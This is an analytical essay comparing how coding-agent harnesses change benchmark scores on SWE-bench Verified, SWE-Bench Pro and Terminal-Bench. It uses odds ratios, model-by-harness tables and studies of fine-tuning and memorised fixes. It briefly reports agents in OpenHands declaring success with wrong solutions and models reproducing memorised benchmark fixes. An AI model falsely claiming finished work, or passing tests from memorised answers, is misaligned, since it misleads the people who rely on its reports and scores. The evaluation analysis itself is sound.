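A harness also has little room to raise scores this close to 100%. GLM-5.3 failed only 28 of the 642 tasks in its worst harness, so a better harness could have added at most 4.4 points. One way to allow for this is to compare the odds of success, meaning passes divided by failures. Kimi K3's odds were about 24 to 1 in Pi and 42 to 1 in OpenCode, a ratio of 1.8. The same ratio would raise a model's pass rate from 50% to about 64%. Inkling's spread in points is more than four times as large as Kimi K3's, but the odds ratio between its best and worst harnesses is 2.1, not much higher than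 Kimi K3's.

This conversion is rough because it assumes that the harness changes the odds equally for easy and hard tasks, and because Kimi K3's ratio depends on just 23 tasks where the two outcomes differed. The 51 tasks that Dan and colleagues classify as hard give a more direct check. Depending on the harness, GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 of them, Kimi K3 solved 41 to 45, and Inkling solved 21 to 32, which are spreads of 2, 8 and 22 percentage points. With so few tasks, chance could explain much of this pattern, but we would also expect it if high scores on the full set hide some of the harness's effect.

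### Models that pass about half the tasks

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) tested models with much lower scores. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, Alibaba's 400-task extension of Terminal-Bench. They chose the tasks at random within eight categories before running any model. Each attempt had a 15-minute limit.

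| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus (%) | MiniMax M2.5 (%) | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48 | 38 | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands | 50 | 46 | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50 | 46 | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

Pass rates differed by no more than two points for Qwen and eight for MiniMax. These scores had plenty of room to rise or fall, so they don't have the problem seen with SWE-Bench Pro V2. But the sample is small. The 95% interval for MiniMax's eight-point gap runs from zero to 18 points in OpenCode's favour, and the interval for Qwen's two-point gap runs from 12 points in OpenCode's favour to eight in Goose's. The results are compatible with the harnesses performing equally well, but also with differences that would matter a great deal on a leaderboard.

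Vats and Golev also gave the three harnesses nearly identical system prompts, including a shared guide to debugging, testing and other common work. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of tools and context management, but it removes one way harnesses normally differ, so the shipped versions' scores could be further apart.

OpenCode's reported token use per solved task is about 40 times Goose's, but the Goose figures are hard to believe. With Qwen, they work out at about 13,500 tokens per attempt over an average of 18 turns, or roughly 750 tokens per turn. A harness that sends the system prompt and the growing history with every call would normally use far more. Goose reports only a single total, which may leave out text that the harness sent repeatedly. Vats and Golev say that differences in token accounting may contribute to the gap, but they consider the 40-fold ratio robust.

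*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) corrected such an error in the cost results of an earlier version. The software had treated cached tokens the same way for three harnesses that reported them differently, which overstated the cost of one harness by roughly five to eight times. Smaller differences in token use are more plausible. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every harness.

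Vats and Golev also found that each harness had its own pattern of failure, and that the pattern was similar for both models:

- In Goose, failed attempts most often ended when the agent stopped voluntarily without declaring the task complete.
- In OpenHands, agents more often declared success with a wrong solution or used up their 40 turns.
- In OpenCode, failures often came from running out of time. Agents there averaged about two turns per task in which they neither changed a file nor ran a new command, compared with 0.2 or 0.3 in Goose.

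They infer that Goose stops honestly when it is stuck and that users can trust OpenCode when it claims success. The classification may not support this. It counts a false claim of success only when the agent has formally signalled that it is finished. It found none in 100 attempts each with Goose and OpenCode, but it would also find none if those harnesses didn't record the signal. OpenCode also had no limit on turns, so it couldn't fail by reaching one. Some of the patterns therefore reflect how each harness reports the end of an attempt, and may have little to do with how the model behaves.

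The harnesses may also suit different kinds of work. On tasks that required writing a new program, agents passed 69% of attempts in OpenHands and 38% in each of the other two. On machine-learning tasks, OpenHands had the lowest pass rate. Similar averages could therefore hide large differences in opposite directions, though each harness had only 16 attempts in each category.

In a clearer example, Arjmandi ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's agent toolkit and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex toolkit, and ran both models in deepagents, a neutral harness. Each combination had two attempts at each of the same 80 private tasks. Opus 4.8 passed 48.8% with Anthropic's toolkit and 50.0% with deepagents, while GPT-5.5 passed 55.6% with Codex and 54.4% with deepagents. The 95% intervals for the difference (developer's harness minus deepagents) run from −10.0 to +7.5 points for Opus 4.8 and from −4.4 to +6.9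 for GPT-5.5.

The near tie for Opus came from two large and opposite results. On 61 tasks from the company's own code, Anthropic's harness scored 9.0 points lower than deepagents. On 19 programming-contest problems, it scored 23.7 points higher. Weighted by the number of tasks, these almost cancel:

(61 × −9.0 + 19 × 23.7) / 80 ≈ −1.2

A benchmark with a different mix of tasks could have produced a clear winner. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data and says a new study should test it. He also selected the 80 tasks partly because the two developers' systems had disagreed on them, so they were more likely than a random sample to reveal differences. Even so, the result counts against inferring from equal average scores that the choice of harness doesn't matter for a particular task.

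### Seven models in three harnesses on Terminal-Bench

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied more models in the same middle range of scores. Their aim was to learn how coding agents fail, but their data includes results for seven models, each run in three neutral harnesses on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent (%) | OpenHands (%) | Terminus 2 (%) | Spread (points) |
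|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34 | 45 | 39 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 | 35 | 40 | 5 |
| Devstral 2 | 36 | 31 | 41 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27 | 35 | 43 | 16 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 33 | 31 | 33 | 2 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 29 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19 | 30 | 40 | 21 |

These pass rates mostly support the first view. The average spread is almost ten points, and the best harness changes from model to model. Models differ by 14 to 17 points within a single harness, so changing the harness sometimes matters as much as changing the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro is last by eight points in mini-SWE-agent but only three points behind the leader in Terminus 2.

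Chance could explain some of these differences. With about 89 attempts per combination of model and harness and pass rates near 35%, the best and worst of three equally good harnesses might differ by as much as eight or nine points on average. The differences for DeepSeek and Gemini are larger and harder to attribute to chance.

The comparison was also less controlled than the grid suggests. Zhao and colleagues took 71.4% of the runs from earlier work and generated the rest themselves, following the same protocol. They left out runs that timed out or ended abnormally because they wanted complete records of how agents behaved. But a pass rate normally counts a timeout as a failure, so if one harness timed out more often than the others, leaving out those runs would make it look better than it was. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias their data and describe their comparisons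 between systems as observational.

One of their examples suggests how a capable model can fail for reasons unrelated to its technical knowledge. Gemini, running in mini-SWE-agent, had to create a shared directory and set its permissions. It tried to use sudo, which runs commands with administrator rights, and the system reported that sudo wasn't installed. Gemini wrongly concluded that it lacked permission and built the directory in the wrong place. A harness that made the model check its assumptions might have prevented the error, as StateM's checks did in the web-server task.

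Zhao and colleagues examined 1,184 failed attempts and classed 57.9% of the decisive errors as epistemic, meaning that the model had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it, or acted on an assumption it had not checked. These were the largest category in all 21 combinations of model and harness, accounting for 44% to 80% of failures. The main cause of failure was therefore the same in every harness, although the pass rates in this grid count against the second view.

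## How far SWE-bench Verified scores move with the harness

All seven models in that grid date from 2025, so supporters of the second view can reply that newer models depend less on their harness. If they are right, the spread should shrink as models improve. SWE-bench Verified is a good benchmark for checking this because developers and outside testers have run it since August 2024.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

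*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collects public scores by model and harness. These scores come from many testers, who may have used different settings. Two other groups avoided this problem by running each model in several harnesses themselves. The Qwen Team tested seven models in SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands, with a limit of 300 turns per task (*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, 2026). Vals AI ran two recent models in shipped agents and in mini-SWE-agent.

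In the table, "developer's own" means a score that the model's developer reported from its own harness.

| Model | Year | Lowest score (%) | Highest score (%) | Spread (points) | Who ran them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | SWE-agent, 23.2 | Agentless, 38.8 | 15.6 | Various |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | SWE-agent with tools, 49.0 | PatchPilot, 53.6 | 4.6 | Various |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | mini-SWE-agent, 52.8 | Developer's own, 63.7 | 10.9 | Various |
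| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | mini-SWE-agent, 64.9 | Developer's own, 72.7 | 7.8 | Various |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | mini-SWE-agent, 68.4 | SWE-agent, 76.0 | 7.6 | Qwen Team |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | mini-SWE-agent, 74.2 | Developer's own, 76.2 | 2.0 | Various |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | mini-SWE-agent, 76.8 | Developer's own, 80.9 | 4.1 | Various |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | mini-SWE-agent, 77.8 | OpenHands, 79.0 | 1.2 | Qwen Team |
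| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | Factory's agent, 76.2 | mini-SWE-agent, 82.6 | 6.4 | Vals AI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | Claude Code, 85.8 | mini-SWE-agent, 88.6 | 2.8 | Vals AI |

The number of attempts behind each score is often unclear, and Guo and colleagues warn that retry budgets differ between their sources. Each of Vals AI's scores corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 500, which is consistent with counting one attempt per task.

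The table leaves out two scores that Guo and colleagues group with scores from a different model. They report a 20-point range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the lowest score is from June 2024, before Anthropic released the improved October version. They also list a score for Opus 4 in the same row as scores for Opus 4.5.

The spread between harnesses has narrowed over time, but unevenly. GPT-5.5's spread is larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, although GPT-5.5 is far more capable. mini-SWE-agent has the lowest score in every 2025 row but the highest in both 2026 rows. Newer models may need less help from the harness, but mini-SWE-agent has also changed. According to the SWE-bench team, version 1 extracted commands from the model's text, version 2 uses the tool calling built into the model's interface, and results from the two aren't necessarily comparable. If the early scores came from version 1,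 improvements to mini-SWE-agent explain part of the narrowing.

The trend is even harder to see because testers report different scores for the same model and harness. Guo and colleagues list Claude Sonnet 4 at 72.4% in SWE-agent and 70.4% in OpenHands. *Confucius Code Agent* (2025), which counts one attempt per task, reverses the order, with 66.6% in SWE-agent and 72.8% in OpenHands. Verdent, a company that sells a coding agent, found in its *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* that switching cloud providers changed Sonnet 4.5's score by up to 1.2 points.

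Opus 4.5's reported scores vary as much within one harness as they do across harnesses. Its scores in mini-SWE-agent include 76.4% from Vals AI, 76.8% in Guo and colleagues' table, 77.8% from the Qwen Team and 76.2% on Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (Score)*, a page that collects published results. These scores span 1.6 points, while the Qwen Team's scores across three harnesses span 1.2 points. Reasoning effort made more difference than either, since Opus 4.5 scored only 74.4% in mini-SWE-agent at medium effort.

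### Claude Code and Codex on the same tasks

GPT-5.5 solved 413 of the 500 tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 382 in Codex, according to Vals AI. That 31-task gap is probably too large to be due to chance. Opus 4.8 solved 14 fewer tasks in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent, but that gap might be due to chance.

GPT-5.5 scored lower in Codex than in mini-SWE-agent on the easier tasks, but not on the hardest ones. It passed 92% of tasks rated at under 15 minutes of human work in mini-SWE-agent and 86% in Codex. On tasks rated at 15 minutes to an hour, it passed 81% in mini-SWE-agent and 74% in Codex. On the 42 tasks rated at one to four hours, it passed half in both. If Codex lacked something that difficult work requires, we'd expect the gap to be larger on the harder tasks.

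The attempts in Codex may have been less thorough. They took under two minutes and cost $0.65 on average, compared with seven minutes and $1.36 in mini-SWE-agent. With Opus 4.8, Claude Code was also much quicker and cheaper than mini-SWE-agent. Less time can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-5.5 spent nearly seven minutes per task in Factory's agent and passed only 76.2%.

Comparisons that include Claude Code may not hold the model constant. SWE-rebench, a related benchmark, reports that when it tested Opus 4.5, Claude Code used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 for some actions, which may have affected the ranking. If Claude Code did the same with Opus 4.8, part of the gap comes from using a weaker model for some actions.

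Developers' own scores usually exceed those Vals AI gets with mini-SWE-agent. The online directory There's An AI For That lists self-reported scores of 80.8% for Opus 4.6 (2.6 points above Vals AI's), 87.6% for Opus 4.7 (5.6 points above) and 80.4% for Qwen 3.7 Max (11.6 points above). The gap has not narrowed across these models, which date from February, April and May 2026.

Guo and colleagues are too confident in attributing developers' advantage of two to four points to harness decisions, such as the prompt and the choice among candidate fixes. For Gemini 3 Pro, they compare Google's 76.2% with 74.2% in mini-SWE-agent, but Vals AI got 76.4% with the same model in the same minimal harness, which leaves Google with no advantage.

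### What Epoch AI changed

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for Epoch AI, concluded that harnesses mattered as much as models. In their most extreme example, DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% in Epoch AI's own tests, while its developer reported 57.6% with the Agentless harness.

At the time, Epoch AI's harness used tools from SWE-agent 1.0.1, and some models often couldn't call them correctly, which ended the attempt in failure. Agentless avoids that risk by taking the model through a fixed sequence of finding the fault, writing a repair and checking it, so the model never has to choose tools in an interactive loop. The 25-point gap therefore probably reflects R1's trouble with the tools more than its ability to fix bugs.

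Epoch AI addressed this in February 2026 with version 2.0.0 of its setup, which gives models a command line, a text editor in Anthropic's format and a patching tool in OpenAI's format. It chose these formats because other developers often adopt them and they have changed little over several generations of models. Scores rose, but Epoch AI gives no before-and-after figures, so how much an unchanged model gained is unknown.

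Scores from the new setup still fall short of developers' claims. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a blog post about the upgrade, compares Epoch AI's 68% for GPT-5.1 with OpenAI's 76.3% and blames the harness for the whole gap. But reasoning settings and the choice of tasks could also have differed. Scores from another neutral harness suggest that Epoch AI's isn't unusually poor:

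| Model | Epoch AI's harness (%) | mini-SWE-agent, Vals AI (%) | Developer's own (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68 | 69.8 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74 | 75.8 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 76.4 | 76.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77 | 76.4 | 80.9 |

The last three scores in the first column come from Epoch AI's model pages, and OpenAI's score for GPT-5.2 comes from Steel.dev, which collects leaderboard results. A model's scores on the two neutral harnesses never differ by more than 3.4 points, even though separate organisations ran them. This supports the second view, at least for harnesses whose tools the models can use.

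### Fifty tasks in two harnesses

A model can score much lower in a harness that suits the task badly, as Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard shows. Its *SWE-bench Verified Mini* page reports results on a random subset of 50 tasks for two harnesses, SWE-Agent and the more general HAL Generalist Agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at high reasoning effort, passed 72% of the tasks in SWE-Agent and 40% in the generalist harness. Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 24% and 2%, respectively.

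Most of these scores come from a single run, and with 50 tasks the standard error on a score near 50% is about seven points. A 32-point gap is still far too large to be due to chance. Sonnet 4.5 is a capable model, which the Qwen Team measured at 76.0% on the full benchmark, yet it can still lose almost half its score in the wrong harness.

Some of the generalist harness's results look like technical failures. OpenAI's o3 scored 0% in it and 46% in the other harness, yet the 0% run cost $586, about $100 more than the other. A model that can fix almost half the bugs shouldn't do that much work and fix none. Supporters of the second view can fairly say that such a harness isn't competent for this benchmark, but that makes their claim harder to test, because the claim is true by definition if "competent" just means scoring about as well as other harnesses.

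### Whether models need less help or have less room to improve

A model that searches, edits and checks its own work well gains little from a harness that organises those steps, so its scores would vary less between harnesses, on other tasks as well as on this benchmark. But the variation can also shrink simply because scores on this benchmark approach 100%.

Comparing the odds of success, as with the SWE-Bench Pro V2 scores, accounts for this and makes the decline in the table look smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's spread of 10.9 points corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.6, and GPT-5.5's spread of 6.4 points to about 1.5. The Qwen Team's result for Opus 4.5 is the exception, with an odds ratio below 1.1.

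The newest models have even less room to improve with a different harness. Claude Opus 5 leads Vals AI's September 2026 list with 97.0% in mini-SWE-agent. It failed only 15 tasks, so another harness could add at most three points. (Dan and colleagues' study of 642 tasks had the same limitation.) A bad harness could still lower the score, but Vals AI lists Opus 5 with only one harness.

The Qwen Team's results help to separate the two explanations because they include SWE-bench Pro, where the same models passed about half the tasks or fewer:

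| Model | Verified: SWE-agent (%) | Verified: mini-SWE-agent (%) | Gap | Pro: SWE-agent (%) | Pro: mini-SWE-agent (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2 | 77.8 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 50.2 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0 | 68.4 | 7.6 | 50.5 | 43.0 | 7.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 74.2 | 70.4 | 3.8 | 45.1 | 39.4 | 5.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 74.8 | 70.4 | 4.4 | 40.8 | 39.1 | 1.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 73.2 | 70.8 | 2.4 | 47.3 | 42.8 | 4.5 |
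| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.2 | 67.2 | 3.0 | 46.0 | 32.4 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.6 | 71.1 | −0.5 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 4.0 |

SWE-agent gave Opus 4.5 almost no advantage over mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro, even though Opus had plenty of room to improve there. This is the best evidence that some models depend less on their harness. But Sonnet 4.5, which scored almost as well as Opus in SWE-agent, scored about 7.5 points lower in mini-SWE-agent on both benchmarks, so a capable model can still depend on its harness.

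Across the seven models, the average gap rises from 3.0 points on Verified to 5.5 on Pro. DeepSeek accounts for more than half of that increase. Anyone who tested DeepSeek only on Verified would have badly underestimated how much the harness can affect its score.

Training can also explain a small spread. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3-Coder-Next on recorded attempts from six harnesses, including all three in its Verified test, where the model's scores differ by only 0.7 points. The team also found that training on one harness transferred only weakly to others. A model can therefore appear independent of its harness because it was tested in harnesses it was trained on. Such training doesn't guarantee a small spread, however. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, Qwen3-Coder-Next's scores ranged from 56.2% to 64.3% across the same three harnesses.

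The Qwen Team also measured how reliably models write tool calls in the format a harness expects. If the harness can't parse the calls, the model's programming skill doesn't help. On the team's in-house test, GLM-4.7 followed one product's format every time and never followed another's.

### How memorised fixes could hide the effect

SWE-bench Verified uses public code, so the human-written fixes may be in models' training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test for this in which GPT-5 prompted three other models for up to 15 turns per task, varying its prompts to draw out details they shouldn't have been able to give. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a short piece of the bug report. Opus 4.5 named the file and function that another fix had changed and quoted a comment from the code word for word.

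A model that remembers this much barely needs a harness. It doesn't have to search the project, and a bad summary of its earlier work can't make it forget where the bug is. If a model passes a share m of the tasks from memory in any harness, then

observed spread = (1 − m) × spread on the remaining tasks

If m is 60%, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 4. We can't determine the real value of m from OpenAI's test, which shows that models remember some fixes but not how often they rely on them in an ordinary attempt.

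Recent scores give more reason to suspect that models have learned the answers. In Vals AI's results, Opus 4.5 passed 88% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes but only 40% of those rated at one to four hours. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 passed 97% of the short tasks and 100% of the long ones. Brand and Denain report that the human fixes average five changed lines in the short tasks and 50 in the long ones, so the difference in difficulty isn't trivial. DeepSeek's model may have closed the gap because it is much better at programming or because it had learned the answers.

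OpenAI's audit makes skill alone a less likely explanation. Its reviewers found serious flaws in about 82 (59.4%) of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had often failed. One task requires a function name that isn't in the bug report. Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in total, so it passed at least 67 of the flawed ones if Vals AI used the original tests. A model may be able to pass some flawed tasks by guessing what a project's developers would do, but memory would make them much easier.

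OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of memorised answers on SWE-bench Pro than on Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But Pro is also harder, so a wider gap between harnesses there could come from less memorisation or from more room to improve. Neither explanation easily accounts for Opus 4.5's small gap on Pro.

New tasks would separate the explanations better. Testers could collect bugs fixed after the model's training ended and select a set that it passes about as often as Verified. If scores varied more between harnesses on this set than on Verified, memorization had probably been hiding the difference. Testers could then run the same harnesses on harder new tasks, of which the model passes about half. A wide spread only on the harder set would suggest that Verified scores are too close to the maximum to vary much, while a small spread on both sets would suggest that the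 model depends little on its harness.

A check that takes less work could use existing tasks. Testers could use OpenAI's questioning method to sort the tasks by whether a model can recite the fix, then compare harnesses within each group. They would need results for individual tasks, like those *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) released for another set of comparisons. They would also need to control for difficulty, since the fixes a model can recite may be shorter and easier.

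## Whether developers' own agents beat neutral harnesses on Terminal-Bench

When Vals AI ran SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored lower in their developers' agents, Codex and Claude Code, than in mini-SWE-agent. Arjmandi notes that practitioners commonly assume a model solves more tasks in its own developer's agent. If they're right, a tester could find the most a model can do by running only that agent. Terminal-Bench is a good place to check because its team has run a dozen models in both their developers' agents and Terminus 2.

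### Twelve models in two harnesses each

The first six rows below come from the version 2.1 leaderboard, where a member of the Terminal-Bench team ran and verified every result. The other six come from the team's comparison of versions 2.0 and 2.1, which Snorkel AI reproduces. Terminus 2 is the team's own harness, so any bias in the setup would probably favour it over the developers' own agents.

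| Model | Shipped agent | Shipped agent (%) | Terminus 2 (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI | 83.4 | 78.2 | +5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 83.1 | 80.4 | +2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 78.9 | 74.6 | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 69.7 | 66.1 | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 70.7 | 70.3 | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini CLI | 66.3 | 74.4 | −8.1 |
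| GPT-5.4 | Codex CLI | 77.3 | 54.8 | +22.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Codex CLI | 66.1 | 36.9 | +29.2 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Codex CLI | 79.1 | 68.5 | +10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 70.1 | 63.8 | +6.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 58.5 | 51.5 | +7.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini CLI | 56.9 | 54.2 | +2.7 |

All nine OpenAI and Anthropic models score higher in their developer's own agent than in a neutral harness. A lead as small as Fable 5's could be chance, but nine leads in the same direction probably aren't all chance. The leads are smaller for newer models, at 2.7 to 5.2 points for the four released since April 2026 and 6.3 to 29.2 points for the five older ones. The newer models' higher scores can't be the whole reason, because Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored about the same in Claude Code, but Claude Code's lead over Terminus 2 was 6.3 points with Opus 4.6 and 3.6 with Opus 4.7.

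The two largest gaps probably come from a problem with running the GPT-5.4 models in Terminus 2. GPT-5.4 scored 1.8 points below GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex CLI, but 13.7 points below it in Terminus 2. The team doesn't explain this. The model may have handled Terminus 2's text format for commands badly, or the two harnesses may have used different reasoning settings. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page warns that evaluators can't always see these settings.

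Google's models do not consistently score higher in Gemini CLI, and the published scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro conflict. Snorkel AI's copy of the leaderboard used to match the official one, but in a later copy the model scores 65.8% in Gemini CLI and 65.6% in Terminus 2, both almost five points lower than in the earlier copy. In the team's comparison of versions, the model scores 70.7% in Terminus 2 and 67.1% in Gemini CLI. No source explains the differences, so the model's actual level is uncertain, but Gemini CLI does not lead by even half a point in any of the three sets of scores.

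Gemini 3 Pro scored 8.1 points higher in Terminus 2 than in Gemini CLI in both copies of the leaderboard. On the official leaderboard, its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, beats it by 4.4 points in Gemini CLI but trails it by 4.1 points in Terminus 2. Someone who tested only in Terminus 2 would conclude that the update had made the model worse at this kind of work.

Shipped agents did less well against Terminus 2 before the team repaired the 28 faulty tasks. On version 2.0, Terminus 2 beat the shipped agent with three of the seven models compared: Opus 4.6 (by 4.9 points), Gemini 3 Flash (4.3) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (1.7). On version 2.1, it beat the shipped agent only with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Between the two versions, the seven models' scores rose by an average of 7.1 points in the shipped agents and 2.5 points in Terminus 2.

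Some of that difference may come from updates to the shipped agents between runs. The repairs may also have favoured those agents, since the Terminal-Bench team found that eight tasks allowed too little memory, processing power or time for at least one valid approach to finish consistently.

### Stronger rivals than Terminus 2

A developer's own agent can beat Terminus 2 without being the best harness for its model. *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026), a chart from the trade publication R&D World, includes results that Anthropic reported for its own models in mini-SWE-agent. The next table compares them with the leaderboard scores.

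| Model | Shipped agent (%) | Terminus 2 (%) | mini-SWE-agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 | 74.6 | 82.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1 | 80.4 | 84.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4 | 78.2 | about 81 to 83 |

Opus 4.8 scored 3.8 points higher in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, than in Claude Code. With GPT-5.5, Codex CLI's lead shrinks to between zero and about two points when the comparison is with mini-SWE-agent. Anthropic and the Terminal-Bench team may have used different limits and reasoning settings, so these results don't prove that mini-SWE-agent is better. But they are consistent with Vals AI's results on SWE-bench Verified, and they suggest that developers' own agents lead Terminus 2 partly because Terminus 2 is a weak baseline.

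Fable 5's result is harder to interpret because safety refusals interrupted 20.9% of its attempts in Anthropic's test, and the older Opus 4.8 then took over. Mythos 5, which has the same underlying weights as Fable 5, scored 88.0%. A safety system can therefore lower a score by several points, and someone comparing harnesses could mistake this for a harness effect.

Scores for the same model also vary with who runs the test. OpenAI reports 88.0% for GPT-5.5, 4.6 points above the team's result in Codex CLI. The chart doesn't list the harness or settings behind OpenAI's figure, so either could account for the difference.

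The strongest evidence against developers' own agents comes from ForgeCode, an outside company's harness, although that company tuned it and submitted the scores. On version 2.0, ForgeCode beat Codex CLI by 5.8 points with GPT-5.4 and Gemini CLI by 17.1 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also beat Claude Code with Opus 4.6. The repairs may have narrowed those leads.

Specialised harnesses can also win on the work they target. Snowflake's *A Data Engineering Benchmark for AI Agents* reports results on 103 tasks in building and fixing data pipelines. With Claude Opus 5, Snowflake's own harness, CoCo, solved 73.8% of tasks, about four points more than Claude Code. With GPT-5.6 Sol, CoCo beat Codex by 3.6 points, and with Claude Sonnet 5 it tied with Claude Code. Snowflake co-created the benchmark and sells CoCo, so the small leads need independent confirmation. The tie is more persuasive because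 Snowflake had no commercial reason to want it.

FrontierHarness, a comparison hosted by the company Runta, ran Kimi K3 in 12 configurations of nine harnesses, with 30 attempts per configuration. The model passed 56.7% of attempts in Kimi Code, its developer's own agent, compared with 66.7% in Codex and 63.3% in Claude Code. Those gaps are only three and two passes, which is too little to show that Kimi Code is worse, but the results also don't show the advantage that many practitioners expect from a developer's own agent.

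### Training a model on one harness

The usual explanation for a model scoring higher in its developer's own agent is training. If the developer trains the model on attempts made in that agent, the model learns the agent's tool names, argument formats and error messages, as well as when to plan, edit or stop. In an unfamiliar harness, the model has to work these things out from the prompt.

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, studied this in open models with 30 to 32 billion parameters. They built software that translates messages between a coding agent and its model, so that another company's model can run in an unmodified Claude Code. They compared two general models with four versions of them that were fine-tuned (trained further) on coding attempts. The scores are on SWE-bench Verified, and the researchers allowed up to 100 turns in their own runs.

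| Model | OpenHands (%) | Claude Code (%) | OpenCode (%) | mini-SWE-agent (%) | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before fine-tuning | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 | 21.0 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 | 44.2 |
| SERA-32B | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, before fine-tuning | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 | 13.6 |
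| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 | 29.3 |

The SWE-Lego and Nebius models learned from attempts recorded in OpenHands, and both score highest in that harness. Thangarajah and colleagues point out that every fine-tuned model has a wider spread of scores across harnesses than either general model. They conclude that fine-tuning creates the dependence on a harness.

I'd expect some of that widening anyway, because the fine-tuned models have higher scores and so have further to fall.

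Qwen3-32B's score drops by nearly three-quarters from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent, while SWE-Lego's drops by less than a third. The setups may also differ, because the fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores come from earlier reports and Thangarajah and colleagues ran the other harnesses themselves.

Fine-tuning also helped in most of the unfamiliar harnesses. SWE-Lego gained 23.6 points over Qwen3-32B in OpenHands and 29.6 in mini-SWE-agent. It scored below Qwen3-32B only in OpenCode, which couldn't read the format of its tool calls, so most attempts contained no usable action. For SERA and Nex-N1, requests failed in Claude Code because the models' context limits conflicted with a limit built into the harness. The researchers fixed this by extending the models' context.

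A second experiment is better evidence because the researchers controlled the training. They collected 576 successful attempts by another model, GLM-4.7, in Claude Code, and fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on them. Then they tested it in three harnesses:

| Harness | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, version used for training | 42.8 | 52.8 | +10.0 |
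| OpenCode | 46.0 | 47.6 | +1.6 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 35.4 | 39.2 | +3.8 |

Training on a fairly small set of examples was enough to change the model's best harness from OpenCode to Claude Code, which then led by 5.2 points. This is what the training explanation predicts. The trained model also scored 54.6% in a newer release of Claude Code with different tool definitions, so it hadn't merely memorised the old ones.

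Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to planning. A version trained only on the planning phase, before any code changes, scored 53.8% in Claude Code. But the model could explore the code during that phase, which averaged about 25 turns per task, so the training probably also taught it to use Claude Code's search and reading tools. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't separated the effect of planning from the effect of general exposure to successful attempts.

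The experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Large developers can train on far more attempts and on several harnesses at once (the Qwen Team used six). That might explain why Fable 5 scores only 2.7 points lower with Terminus 2 than with Claude Code.

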